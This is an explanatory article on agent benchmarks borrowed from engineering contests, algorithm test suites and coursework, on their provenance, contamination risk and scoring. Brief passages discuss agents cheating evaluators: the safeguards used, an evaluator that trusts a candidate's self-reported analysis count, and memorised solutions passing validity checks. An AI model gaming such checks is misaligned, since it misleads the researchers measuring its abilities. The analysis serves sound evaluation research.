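# Agent benchmarks built from engineering competitions, academic test suites and coursework: provenance, contamination and reuse

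## What an agent benchmark consists of and why builders borrow tasks

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well AI agents work. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter, files or the web. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text and code, called training data, much of it from the public internet. The training cutoff is the date after which developers added nothing to this data.

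Many benchmark builders take tasks from student engineering competitions, collections of test problems that academics use to compare algorithms, simulators, or university coursework. These tasks usually come with a clear problem statement, a program that scores solutions, and results that people have achieved. They often come with published solutions too, which may have been in the training data of the model under test. A good score on a borrowed task could therefore mean either that the agent can do the engineering or that the model had already seen the answer, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

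### The parts of a task

In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task is one test that specifies what the agent receives and what counts as success. One run at it is called a trial, and careful testers carry out several because a model's output varies each time. A program then checks and scores the agent's work. Anthropic calls this program a grader, while others call it a verifier or an evaluator. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. A benchmark score always measures the model and the harness together.

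Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026), or Frontier-Eng for short, is a convenient specimen, because all 47 of its engineering tasks have the same form. Einsia AI built it with Navers Lab and released it on 15 April 2026. Each task is a triple:

$$\tau = (C, x_0, E)$$

The context *C* is what the agent may read about the problem. The starting solution *x*₀ is a working program or design for the agent to improve. The evaluator *E* takes any candidate *x* and returns a score *s(x)* and a feasibility flag *v(x)*, which is 1 if the candidate meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise.

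In one of the tasks, the agent writes a control policy for a data centre. The context describes computers whose jobs can wait, a cooling plant whose power draw depends on the weather and the heat load, and a battery that can store cheap or renewable energy. It also includes the simulator's dynamics and the four scenarios on which the evaluator will run the policy. The starting solution is a controller that defers no jobs, cools just enough to prevent a thermal shutdown and does not use the battery.

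The evaluator runs a candidate through 192 simulated hours in each scenario and adds up carbon emissions and water use. It then repeats the scenarios with the do-nothing controller for comparison. A crash or an illegal action in any scenario sets *v(x)* to 0. Otherwise each scenario gets a score of its own. With *c* and *w* for the fractions of carbon and water that the policy saves there, and *d* and *l* for the numbers of dropped and overdue jobs, that score is

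$$\max\left(0,\ 100\sqrt{0.85\,c + 0.15\,w} - 5d - \tfrac{l}{2}\right)$$

and *s(x)* is the mean over the four scenarios. The square root makes early savings worth more than later ones. A policy that cuts carbon and water by 4% earns 20 points before penalties, and it needs a 16% cut to earn 40. Going from 4% to 5% in every scenario adds about 2.4 points. A dropped job takes 5 points off its own scenario and so 1.25 off the mean, which means that two dropped jobs are enough to cancel the gain. So the formula builds in a judgement about engineering priorities, and an agent that does well has done well by that judgement.

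A starting solution of this sort, which works but is weak, is called a baseline. Many task authors also have a reference solution, which is correct or strong. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task because it proves that the task is solvable and that the evaluator accepts a correct answer. For many engineering problems nobody knows the optimum, and the nearest substitute is the best-known value, which is the best published score.

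### Passing a test and improving a design

Many agent benchmarks score each task as a pass or a fail. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent repairs reported bugs in open-source Python software, and a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Anthropic reports that models' scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% in a year. Pass-or-fail scoring works well enough for bug-fixing but poorly for designing a truss or a battery-charging schedule, because a design that meets all its constraints can usually still be made lighter or faster.

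Frontier-Eng instead records the best feasible score that the agent reaches within a budget of *B* attempts:

$$s^{\star} = \max\{\,s(x_t) : 0 \le t \le B,\ v(x_t) = 1\,\}$$

The agent proposes a candidate, the evaluator runs it, and the agent reads the result and revises. Since every starting solution is feasible, no agent can finish with a lower score than it started with. Some benchmarks combine the two styles. *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents in professional engineering software, scores design-optimisation tasks on quality and the rest on success or failure. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 long software tasks, each scored from 0 to 100% and limited to 20 hours.

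A best-within-budget score means little unless the budget is reported with it. Frontier-Eng ran one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for 500 iterations on every task. The frequency of improvements fell roughly as 1/*t*, where *t* is the iteration, and the size of the *k*-th improvement fell roughly as 1/*k*. At that rate, the total number of improvements grows with the logarithm of the budget, so an agent makes about as many improvements between iterations 250 and 500 as between 50 and 100, and the later ones are smaller. Einsia AI suggests that this pattern may be universal across engineering domains. The fits are decent (*R*² of 0.84 and 0.83), but they come from one model under one harness, which is weak evidence for a universal pattern.

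The harness can also change a score considerably. Frontier-Eng's harnesses are search frameworks, programs that determine which earlier candidate the model revises next and how drastically. On one battery-charging task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 120.80 with OpenEvolve, which favours large rewrites, but only 87.58 with ShinkaEvolve, which favours small steps.

### Ranking the models

Raw scores from different tasks do not average sensibly, since one is in megabits per second and another in kilograms. Frontier-Eng's main metric is therefore the average rank. On each task the builders order the models by *s*\*, with 1 for the best and shared ranks for ties, and then take the mean over all *N* tasks:

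$$R_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{rank}_{i,m}$$

Lower scores are better. The metric can be calculated without knowing the true optimum, which is convenient here. However, a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

In Einsia AI's headline ranking of eight models, GPT-5.4 comes first with an average rank of 3.54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (3.63), GLM-5 (4.34) and DeepSeek V3.2 (4.76). The gap between the first two is very small, about four rank places summed over 47 tasks.

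It is also less secure than it looks. The builders published a second ranking, of nine models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 leads with an average rank of 3.18 and GPT-5.4 has 5.68. The extra model cannot explain the change, because adding one model can worsen another's average rank by at most one place. GPT-5.4's underlying scores must differ between the two rankings. On the battery-charging task, the nine-model ranking puts GPT-5.4 seventh, while the published table of raw scores gives it 121.99, the highest of the nine. The team probably reran GPT-5.4 and did not update every table.

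One of those raw scores comes from a biology task in which the agent predicts protein levels in single cells from RNA measurements. The evaluator compares the predictions with held-out data that it downloads from a fixed web address. Seven of the nine models never improved on the baseline of 0.5467, and gpt-oss-120b reached 0.73. GPT-5.4 scored exactly 1, but measurements of this kind are noisy, so a perfect prediction is hard to believe. The score alone doesn't show whether the agent fetched the answers, the evaluator is flawed, or the table contains a mistake. If the score counted toward the headline ranking, it accounts for roughly all of GPT-5.4's lead.

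Frontier-Eng's ranking dates from early 2026, and newer models have appeared since. Claude Opus 5.5 leads *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, passing 58% of its runs. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *Engineering Index*.

### Where Frontier-Eng's tasks come from

The record of where a task, its data, its evaluator and its solutions came from, and of what changed on the way, is the task's provenance. Frontier-Eng's 47 tasks have mixed origins, and its catalogue shows at least five:

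- student competitions, such as the structural-design contest ISCSO, whose 2015 and 2023 problems both appear;
- academic test suites, such as three families of job-shop scheduling problems;
- university coursework, such as MallocLab, in which students write a memory allocator;
- research simulators, such as the Summit emulators of chemical reactions, which supply three tasks;
- earlier AI benchmarks, such as EngDesign, seven of whose problems Frontier-Eng bundles into a single task.

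To fit the common form, a task from any of these places must reflect a real engineering problem and have a feasible solution to start from. It must also have hard constraints that separate valid designs from invalid ones. Its evaluator must be a program that returns a graded score, with no AI model acting as judge. Competitions and coursework already meet most of these conditions, because their organisers also needed to mark many entries without debating each one.

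### Why builders borrow

*Work Agents*, a survey from October 2026, distinguishes four ways of getting tasks: having experts design them, converting real requests or existing collections, setting them up inside interactive software, and constructing them from professional workspaces. According to the survey, expert design yields the most precise requirements, and tasks built from workspaces come closest to the way people actually delegate work. Borrowing from competitions and coursework is a form of converting existing collections, but it keeps much of the precision of expert design because experts designed those tasks for students and competitors.

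That precision is hard to achieve. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that found a typical flaw. If a task tells the agent to write a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for the script at one particular path, a capable agent can fail through no fault of its own. When a strong model fails a task on every one of many trials, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model. In a problem that students have attempted for several years, most such flaws have already been fixed because students complained about them.

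Evaluators are also hard to get right because they must resist cheating. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy tasks for training AI models, and the quality they mentioned most consistently was robustness against cheating. One founder said that checking an evaluator for ways to cheat takes "many many iterations". A borrowed evaluator has at least held up against human contestants, though contestants with reputations to lose may have tried less hard to exploit it than a model will.

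Human results are the hardest part of a benchmark to buy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* covers seven tasks from machine-learning research competitions and can express an agent's gain relative to that of the top human solution. Without a competition to draw on, a builder would have to recruit skilled people, pay them for days of work and trust them to make a real effort.

Then there is the plain cost of writing. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 rare but possible. Figures in hours vary as widely:

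| Benchmark | Reported effort | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web 2 (web search) | at least 1,000 hours for 130 tasks | about 8 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 3,000 hours for 175 tasks | about 17 |
| FrontierCode (software) | maintainers' time | over 40 |

The first row comes from *Mind2Web 2* (2025), the second from *AgentSynth* (2025) and the third from *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026). The last two also weaken the cost argument for borrowing tasks. *AgentSynth* uses language models to generate computer-use tasks for about $0.10 each. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* turns recorded sessions of people programming with AI into tasks at 1.77 worker hours each, and those hours seem to be mostly the running time of parallel automated processes. Neither method provides human competitors to compare agents with, so cheap generation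 removes only one of the reasons for borrowing tasks.

### What the safeguards leave open

Frontier-Eng guards against cheating in roughly three ways. It keeps the evaluator and its data read-only, often in a separate process, so that the agent cannot change how it is scored. It also recomputes results independently. In a task on distributing material within a beam, for example, the evaluator solves the mechanics itself and ignores any stiffness value that the candidate reports. Finally, some tasks generate or hide the test inputs. An encryption task, for instance, draws random keys at run time so that nobody can hard-code the outputs.

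These measures protect the evaluator from the agent, but they do not address contamination, which is information about a task's answer reaching the model by some route other than the ability under test. Suppose a model saw a winning truss design during training and writes it down from memory. The design is valid, so the read-only evaluator accepts it, the independent recomputation confirms its weight, and the score is excellent. Random keys do not help much either, since a remembered fast implementation of a cipher works for every key.

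None of Frontier-Eng's published experiments tests whether solutions to its tasks were in the models' training data. Other builders have at least taken precautions. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) also borrows well-known mathematical test functions, but disguises their domains and ranges to limit what a model could gain from memory. *FrontierCS 2* keeps its evaluator and reference solutions private.

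Some evidence suggests that the models did not simply recite answers. On the job-shop family where they did best, the top model scored about 96 out of 100. A score of 100 would have meant matching the known optima, so no model reproduced the full set of optimal schedules. This rules out only the crudest kind of contamination, because a model could still have remembered a good method or a published solution that falls short of the record. Remembering methods is part of an engineer's competence, unlike remembering the solution to this particular problem, but a score of 96 is compatible with both.

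## Competitions as a source of tasks

When an engineering or programming contest ends, the organisers usually leave the problem statement, data, scoring rule and final ranking online, all of which are useful to benchmark builders.

A winning entry is useful to a benchmark builder as a reference solution, but once it is public, a model may have access to the answer to the task. A forum post in which the winner explains the method helps a model nearly as much. Popular contests tend to provide the best comparison with human performance, but they also tend to have the most published answers.

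### A student contest in truss design

The International Student Competition in Structural Optimization (ISCSO) is an online contest that three civil engineers in Ankara founded in 2011. Most years it has one problem, to make a truss (a framework of straight bars joined at their ends) as light as possible within certain limits. The founders wanted a benchmark from the start. In *Structural Optimization Problems of the ISCSO 2011-2015*, Kazemzadeh Azad, Kazemzadeh Azad and Hasançebi (2016) complain that researchers kept testing new algorithms on traditional trusses, some of which were no longer challenging.

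The 2015 problem, one of the two that Frontier-Eng borrows, is a flat truss of 45 bars spanning 2,000 inches. It carries loads of 60, 80 and 60 kips (a kip is a thousand pounds of force) towards its right-hand end. The contestant chooses the cross-section of every bar, from 0.1 to 15 square inches in steps of 0.1, and the heights of nine upper joints, in whole inches from 100 to 1,400. These 54 variables allow about 10¹²⁶ possible designs.

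A finite-element program scores each design. Such a program normally divides a structure into many small pieces, but a truss already consists of pieces, so the calculation is short. Each bar acts as a spring with stiffness *EA*/*L*, where *E* is the stiffness of the steel, *A* the bar's cross-section and *L* its length. The program assembles all the springs into one matrix *K* and solves for the displacements *u* of the joints under the loads *f*. The amount by which each bar stretches, Δ*L*, then gives its stress:

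$$K u = f, \qquad \sigma_i = E\,\frac{\Delta L_i}{L_i}, \qquad W = \rho \sum_{i=1}^{45} A_i L_i$$

The design is feasible if no bar's stress exceeds 30 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch) and no joint moves more than 2 inches in either direction. Its score is its weight *W*, calculated using the density of steel, *ρ*. Frontier-Eng's evaluator runs its own finite-element check and returns the negative of the weight, so a higher score is better.

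Human contestants in this competition write or adapt an optimisation program and let it search, which is roughly what an agent does. The skill lies in designing a clever search. In 2013 the problem was a dome of 354 bars, and the organisers supplied only a function that returned a value for any list of 354 integers. The winners, two students from the Technical University of Munich, used that function to work out which bars could share a size, and so cut the number of variables from 354 to 19 without using any information about the structure.

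However, a winning value is not necessarily close to the optimum. The organisers told the 2013 contestants to stop once they got below 15,000, and the winners stopped at 14,938.2. In 2014 the threshold was 4,900 and the winning value was 4,897.62. An agent that beats either value has mostly shown that it continued past the point where contestants were told to stop. The 2015 problem had a limit of 7,000 structural analyses but no target value, so its winning weight is a more meaningful record. Five students, also from Munich, won with 3,861.1045 lb.

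### Which winning designs are in print

The risk of contamination depends heavily on whether the organisers published the designs or just their weights. A model can copy a design, since it is a list of numbers, but can learn from a weight only how well it could do.

Whether the winning design is published depends on the year. Kazemzadeh Azad and colleagues print the winning designs for 2011, 2012 and 2013 in full, bar by bar or group by group. They offer the 2014 design on request and show the 2015 design in a figure instead of a table. The follow-up collection, *A standard benchmarking suite for structural optimization algorithms* (Kazemzadeh Azad and Kazemzadeh Azad, 2023), covers six contests from 2016 to 2022 and gives the winners' weights but not their designs. The organisers have therefore been fairly careful about releasing solutions in recent years, though not necessarily because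 of AI.

Other researchers can unintentionally undo that care. Paknahad, Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of the Self-Adaptive Enhanced Vibrating Particle System (SA-EVPS) Algorithm*, ran eight search algorithms on the 2015 truss and printed each algorithm's best design, including all 45 cross-sections and nine heights. The lightest design weighs 4,205.93 lb. Recalculating the weight from the printed areas and lengths gives about 4,205 lb, so the published numbers are a complete solution. This design is 9% heavier than the winning entry, but a model that had memorised it would start far ahead of one that had not.

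This will probably keep happening, because academics like these problems. *MO-ISCSO* (2025), for example, is a suite of large structural problems with several objectives. Even if a contest's organisers withheld the answers, later papers that used the contest may have published them, so those papers are worth checking.

### Setting the agents beside the students

On Frontier-Eng's version of the 2015 truss, the starting solution scores −5,401.6. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the nine models, with −968.5. Six others scored between −1,120 and −1,319, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never improved on the starting solution. Without the minus sign, Claude Opus 4.6's score looks much better than the students' 3,861.

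It can't be one, at least on the students' problem. A difference in units doesn't explain the figure. The contest used pounds, and Frontier-Eng mentions kilograms when it discusses structural weights in general, but 968.5 kg is 2,135 lb, which would still beat the winners by 45%. Simple statics also shows that no truss that light could hold the contest's loads.

The loads add up to 200 kips. Because they sit towards the right, the left support carries 40 kips and the right one 160. Now imagine a vertical cut through the truss. The bars that cross it must together transmit the shear *V*, which is the net vertical force on either side of the cut. Going from left to right, the shear is 40 kips for the first 1,400 inches, then 20, 100 and 160 kips over three stretches of 200 inches each. A sloping bar transmits shear most cheaply at 45 degrees, and even then each inch of span needs at least 2*V*/*σ*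 cubic inches of steel, where *σ* is the stress limit. Adding this up over the whole span gives

$$W \ \ge\ \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\int |V|\,dx \ =\ \frac{2 \times 0.283 \times 112{,}000}{30}\ \approx\ 2{,}113 \text{ lb}$$

This rules out 968 pounds. It doesn't quite rule out 968 kilograms, but the calculation leaves out the steel a truss needs to resist bending. The engineer A. G. M. Michell worked out in 1904 how to find the least possible weight of a frame with bending included. For a truss that stands above the line between its supports, as this one does, his method replaces the 2 in the formula with 1 + π/2, which raises the minimum to about 2,716 lb.

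| 45-bar truss | Pounds | Kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Best design in Paknahad and colleagues | 4,206 | 1,908 |
| Winner of the 2015 contest | 3,861 | 1,751 |
| Theoretical minimum for the contest's loads and stress limit | 2,716 | 1,232 |
| Frontier-Eng's best score, if in kilograms | 2,135 | 968 |
| Frontier-Eng's best score, if in pounds | 968 | 439 |

So either Frontier-Eng changed the loads, the dimensions or the limits, or its evaluator has a mistake. The task description mentions a 45-bar truss with stress and displacement limits but doesn't list the loads, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. If the evaluator is sound, the scores can still rank the models against one another, but they can't be compared with the students' result. If Frontier-Eng did change the loads, a memorised contest design would at least no longer be the right answer.

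The 2023 task has a similar problem. It asks for a three-dimensional tower of 284 bars, each chosen from a fixed list of sections. The baseline scores about −77.8 million and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 again, about −16.5 million. If the units are kilograms, the best tower would weigh 16,500 tonnes, or 58 tonnes per bar. The winners of the 2018 to 2022 contests reported weights between 4 and 14.4 tonnes for trusses of 260 to 345 bars. The evaluator may use grams, which would put the best tower at a believable 16.5 tonnes, or it may add a large penalty. The organisers' two collections stop at 2022, so they don't include a winning weight for comparison.

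### The rules are part of the problem

Even if a builder gets the loads and units right, the comparison with the students can still fail, because the contest also limited how much anyone could search. The 2015 limit of 7,000 analyses is tight for 54 variables, and much of the challenge was to use those analyses well. Frontier-Eng gives each model 100 iterations, but a candidate can be a program that runs its own search, and the description of the 2015 task doesn't limit how many analyses that program can run. The evaluator for the 2023 tower does check a limit, but it relies on the candidate's own count of its analyses, which is a weakness in a benchmark that otherwise doesn't rely on anything candidates report about themselves.

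Researchers who compare ordinary algorithms have made this sort of mistake for years. Kazemzadeh Azad and Kazemzadeh Azad describe one team that ran several ISCSO problems with a different analysis limit, which made its results impossible to compare with the winners', and another that used the 2019 truss with fewer load cases and variables, which made the problem easier. They also warn that people who re-code a truss from its written description often get the constraints slightly wrong and then report "record" designs that break the original rules.

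To remedy this, they publish the scoring functions as ready-made MATLAB code for each contest. A benchmark builder who wraps that code and counts the calls to it would preserve both the problem and the evaluation budget. This seems clearly better than writing a new finite-element solver, even a correct one.

The same paper also reports 90 runs of a standard search algorithm on each of six contest problems, within the original limits. These results may be a more useful yardstick than the winning designs. The algorithm never matched a winner. Its best design was 2% heavier than the winning one in 2016 but 28% heavier in 2019, when the runs got stuck on quite different shapes of similar weight. An agent that only matches these results has done no better than an off-the-shelf method. One that gets close to the 2019 winner within 200,000 analyses either found a better way to search or already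 knew something about the answer.

### Turning Kaggle contests into offline tests

ISCSO provides one winner and one number a year, whereas Kaggle, a website where companies and researchers post prediction problems, provides rankings that can include thousands of teams. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) turns 75 finished Kaggle competitions into a benchmark of machine-learning engineering. The agent receives the competition's description and training data, builds a model, and submits predictions for a test set whose answers it cannot see.

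Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition closes. In those cases the builders held back part of the public training data as a new test set. They also rewrote the scoring code and checked that sample submissions scored about the same on the new test set as on the old one.

An agent earns a medal if its score would have earned one on the original human leaderboard. Kaggle's thresholds depend on the number of teams. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, bronze goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 5%, and gold to roughly the top ten teams plus one more for every 500 teams entered. With fewer than 100 teams, the top 40% get at least a bronze. A medal can therefore mean beating about 90% of a large field or about 60% of a small one, and both count the same in the headline figure.

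In the original experiments, each attempt lasted up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. The best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview with a harness called AIDE, earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions on average. With eight attempts at each competition, it earned at least one medal in 34.1% of them. By January 2026, the agent ML-Master 2.0 had reached a medal rate of 56.4% under the same 24-hour limit, and much stronger models have come out since. Part of the rise is due to the harnesses, which have become far better at managing a long series of experiments.

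The new test sets weaken the claim that an agent "would have earned a medal". In a competition scored on accuracy, where good entries get about 90% right, chance alone moves a score by about 0.4 percentage points on a test set of 5,000 examples. On a crowded leaderboard, that can decide whether an entry wins a medal. Chance mattered less in the original competition because everyone faced the same examples, so a hard batch lowered everyone's score. The agent is tested on different examples from the people it is ranked against, so the luck no longer cancels. Averaging over 75 competitions reduces the effect of random luck, but it doesn't correct for a new split that is systematically easier.

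Working conditions also differ, with some differences favouring the Kaggle teams and others the agent. The teams usually have weeks or months, can buy as much computing power as they like, and see their score on part of the test data after each submission. The agent gets a day and no such feedback. But many of the competitions are years old, so the agent can use methods and pretrained models that were not available at the time. This would be an advantage even if it had never seen anything about the competition. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rate each competition's difficulty by what an engineer would find hard today. That makes the difficulty categories more sensible, but the medal thresholds are still those of the original year.

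Kaggle winners often publish detailed write-ups and working code on the site's forums, so the contamination risk is much greater than for a student truss contest. The benchmark's builders ran experiments on this risk, which are discussed with the evidence on contamination through training.

### Contest problems without a known best answer

*FrontierCS* (2025), by Mang and colleagues, is the predecessor of *FrontierCS 2*. Ordinary programming contests require a program that gives the right answer within a time limit, and their archives are full of accepted solutions. Many of the 156 problems in *FrontierCS* are instead variants of contest problems that the builders made NP-hard, so no known method solves every case exactly in a reasonable time. One problem is to pack a set of irregular tiles into as small a rectangle as possible, with some points for any valid packing and more for a tighter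 one.

The variant reduces how much a model can gain from memorization. On the original problem, a model can earn full marks by recalling an accepted program from the archive. That program may not apply to the variant. If it does, it provides a decent start, but the score still depends on how much the agent improves on it. Partial scoring also leaves room to measure better models, whereas a pass-or-fail version becomes useless once every model passes. A model could still benefit from memorization if somebody published a strong solution to the variant itself.

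Changing a competition problem means losing the human leaderboard, because the contestants solved the original and their rankings don't apply to the variant. The builders instead had experts write reference solutions, which show what a capable person can do. But one expert's solution is less informative than a ranking of a thousand teams, because it can't show whether a slightly better score is routine or extraordinary.

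### What is left of the human comparison

One claim people make with contest results is that an agent reached a score that most contestants did not. This requires the same problem and the same scorer, but it can hold even when the agent and the contestants had quite different amounts of time and equipment. If only a tenth of the teams in a large competition passed some threshold, the threshold was hard for people, which makes the agent's score easier to interpret. MLE-bench's medals are useful in this sense, with the caveat that the test sets are new. A truss score from an evaluator with the contest's loads would also be useful, even without the 7,000-analysis limit, as long as nobody described it as winning the contest, which is a different claim.

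Showing that an agent is better at the work than the contestants were requires matching their time, computing power, feedback and available methods, which is close to impossible after the fact. Limiting the agent to 24 hours can't be assumed to make up for its more modern tools, since nobody knows how much either affects its place on the leaderboard. A benchmark builder could pay people to redo an old competition under the agent's conditions, but would have to find people who hadn't read the winning write-up. A cleaner test is to enter the agent in a competition that is still running, with the same data and deadline as everyone else.

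## Academic test suites and simulators with published best results

Academics who design algorithms need shared test problems, because otherwise everyone would report results on problems that suit their own method. Unlike a contest, a collection of such problems has no closing date, so researchers work on it for decades and publish each improvement. A benchmark builder who borrows from it can compare an agent with the best published results in the field, though a model may have memorised some of them.

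A "suite" can be a set of fixed problems, a set of reference objects such as circuits, or a simulator, and the risk of memorisation differs a lot between them.

Fixed problems carry the most risk. Frontier-Eng borrows three families of problems from job-shop scheduling, which is about ordering work on machines. ScheduleOpt's *JSPLib*, an online library that tracks the records for such problems, traces them to Adams, Balas and Zawack in 1988 (ABZ), Storer, Wu and Vaccari in 1992 (SWV), and Taillard in 1993. The numbers in each problem, or instance, never change, so a solution found in 1995 is still valid, and a model could memorise it.

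MQT Bench is a public collection of quantum circuits, and in three Frontier-Eng tasks the agent has to rewrite circuits with fewer gates. Summit contains emulators of chemical reactions, which predict the outcome of a reaction under chosen conditions, so an agent can test conditions without a laboratory. A model might have memorized a compact circuit or good reaction conditions from a paper that used the same suite, but it is more likely to have learned a method, such as a standard trick for shortening circuits.

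An emulator can still have a single best answer. On one Summit task, where the agent tries to maximise a reaction's yield, the baseline scores 87.3 and three of the nine models finished on exactly 98.6621, very likely because they found the same optimum. If someone publishes the reaction conditions that produce it, later models could memorise them.

Memorization doesn't explain every strange score. In a second Summit task, the agent looks for the best trade-offs between yield and turnover (roughly, the product made per unit of catalyst). gpt-oss-120b scored exactly 100, while none of the other eight models scored above 83. A score of 100 would normally require a perfect yield and the highest turnover on the scale from the same reaction. That is implausible in real chemistry, so a flaw in the evaluator seems more likely than memorization.

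Simulators contain no answers until somebody sets a goal. MuJoCo and PyBullet are physics engines that calculate how a robot moves, and SustainDC simulates the data centre from the worked example in the first section. Most of what a model can remember about them is how they work, such as the commands, the units and the standard robots. That knowledge doesn't seem to help much. In one task the agent chooses eight numbers that define the gait of MuJoCo's Ant, a four-legged robot that machine-learning researchers have used for years. The starting gait moves it about 2.2 centimetres per second. Six of the nine models ended at 2.3 or less, and the best, gpt-oss-120b, reached 33.

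However, once a benchmark builder chooses the robot, the goal and the scenarios, a simulator task is a fixed problem like any other. It is safer only as long as nobody has published a good solution to that version.

### Why an open-ended score seems safe

Many engineering tasks have no obvious maximum score, which suggests a tempting argument:

1. The problem has no final answer, because it is always possible to improve the design.
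2. The evaluator recalculates the score from the design itself, so an agent gains nothing by knowing which score to claim.
3. Therefore a model cannot get a high score from memory and has to earn it during the test.

Frontier-Eng comes close to saying this. It says that a GPU program can always be faster and a scheduling rule always tighter, and that an agent "must earn" its score from the evaluator. But it is defending the benchmark against cheating, and the argument doesn't work as a defence against contamination.

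Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that no published solution scores much better than what the agent would find by itself. Such a solution usually exists for a problem that academics have worked on for thirty years. Recalculating the score doesn't help, as with the remembered truss in the first section.

Job-shop scheduling is a good test of the argument because here the first premise is often false too, and the value of a remembered solution can be calculated.

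### A small job shop

Coupvent des Graviers, Kobrosly and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Lower and Upper Bounds for the Job-Shop Scheduling Problem Test Instances*, give the standard definition of the job-shop problem. Each job is a sequence of operations that must happen in order. Each operation needs a particular machine for a fixed time, without interruption, and a machine can handle only one operation at a time. The usual aim is to minimise the makespan, which is the time from the start of the first operation to the end of the last.

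Here is an example with three jobs and two machines:

| Job | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | cutter, 3 hours | drill, 2 hours |
| B | cutter, 1 hour | drill, 4 hours |
| C | drill, 1 hour | cutter, 2 hours |

Suppose the cutter takes the jobs in the order A, B, C and the drill takes them in the order C, A, B. Job A leaves the cutter at hour 3 and the drill at hour 5. Job B can only start drilling then, so it finishes at hour 9, which is the makespan.

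Now the cutter starts with the short job and works in the order B, A, C, while the drill works in the order C, B, A. The drill works on C until hour 1, on B until hour 5 and on A until hour 7, without a pause. The cutter finishes at hour 6, so the makespan is 7 hours. No schedule can be shorter, because the drill has seven hours of work.

That last step establishes a lower bound, a makespan that no schedule can beat. Any actual schedule gives an upper bound, and a schedule is optimal when its makespan equals the lower bound.

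Frontier-Eng scores each schedule with

$$\text{score} = \min\left(100,\ 100 \times \frac{\text{target}}{\text{makespan}}\right)$$

where the target is the known optimum or, if nobody has proved one, the best-known value. With a target of 7, the nine-hour schedule earns 77.8 and the seven-hour schedule earns 100. To get those 100 points, somebody who had seen the answer would only need to remember two short sequences, B-A-C and C-B-A. The start times follow from them.

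### What a remembered schedule would earn

The instance abz7 has 20 jobs and 15 machines, which gives 300 operations and about 10²⁷⁶ ways to order them, many of which are impossible to carry out. Its optimal makespan is 656. According to ScheduleOpt, a solver called OptalCP can prove this in less than an hour.

On abz7, a schedule with a makespan of 815 earns 80.5 points, about the baseline's average over the ABZ family, and a makespan of 683 earns 96.0. An agent that had memorized the optimal schedule could submit a program containing the order of the jobs on each machine, 300 numbers in total, and a few lines to compute the start times. It would score 100 on the first attempt without any search. The evaluator checks the machines, the order of operations and the durations, and recalculates the makespan, but a memorized schedule passes these checks because it is valid.

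So abz7 does have a final answer, and so do most of the others:

| Family | Instances | Without a proved optimum | Baseline score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABZ | 5 | 0 | 80.5 | 96.1 |
| SWV | 20 | 3 | 81.6 | 89.5 |
| Taillard | 80 | 12 | 78.8 | 90.8 |

In *Benchmarks for basic scheduling problems*, Taillard (1993) set out to publish unsolved problems of industrial size. According to ScheduleOpt, a solver can now solve 40 of his 80 job-shop instances in less than a minute.

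### Whether an agent could submit one

This could happen only if the task's rules allowed a stored schedule and the model had seen one.

Frontier-Eng's catalogue requires solutions in pure Python and forbids external solvers. Otherwise, an agent could do much of the work by calling a solver, as a human engineer would. The catalogue doesn't mention any rule against programs that contain a finished schedule. Such a rule would be hard to enforce automatically, because a program can start its search from a stored schedule and then hardly search at all.

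A model could have seen the job shop instances and their records, since both are very easy to find. Weise's *jsspInstancesAndResults* collects published results and best-known values in files that anyone can load, and *Job Shop Scheduling Problem Benchmark Instances* (2025), from RWTH Aachen University, packages the problems for Python. But a record of 656, like a winning truss weight, is only a score and doesn't give an agent the solution that achieved it.

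Complete schedules are harder to find. Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues share an optimal schedule for Taillard's ta45, but only as a chart of 600 coloured bars, which would be hard for a model to convert back into numbers. ScheduleOpt offers "best known solutions" as data files, although the tables under that heading on its website list only makespans. It also mentions a site called Optimizizer that verifies upper bounds before publishing them. Verification normally requires a full schedule, so someone is presumably collecting these schedules.

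The clearest case is a set of solver results for PyJobShop, the open-source scheduling package that Lan and Berkhout (2025) describe. Anyone can download the raw results, which include full solutions to several kinds of scheduling problems. They probably include the classic job-shop instances, in which case complete schedules for some of Frontier-Eng's tasks are public.

Still, a list of 300 numbers that appears online once or twice, in a data archive or a chart, is much harder for a model to memorise than a paragraph repeated on thousands of pages. It seems possible, but not very likely, that a model could reproduce the optimal schedule for abz7.

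An agent is far more likely to remember a method. Tabu search, for example, improves a schedule by small swaps and keeps a list of recent moves so that it doesn't undo them. Researchers were already applying it to job shops when Taillard published his instances, and any large model's training data includes descriptions of it. An agent that writes a good tabu search from memory is much like a student who knows how memory allocators usually work before starting MallocLab.

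### What a score below 100 rules out

The best ABZ score, 96.1, is an average over the family's five instances, and Frontier-Eng's tables don't give the score for each one. Five schedules that are each about 4% too long would produce that average, but so would two that score about 90 and three perfect ones, which could have been recalled.

The Taillard score is much better evidence against recall because the family is so large, with 80 instances. A model that improved on the baseline only by reproducing memorized optimal schedules would need them for about 45 instances to raise the average from 78.8 to 90.8, and the largest instances have 2,000 operations each. That is far-fetched, so most of the gain must come from a better scheduling program.

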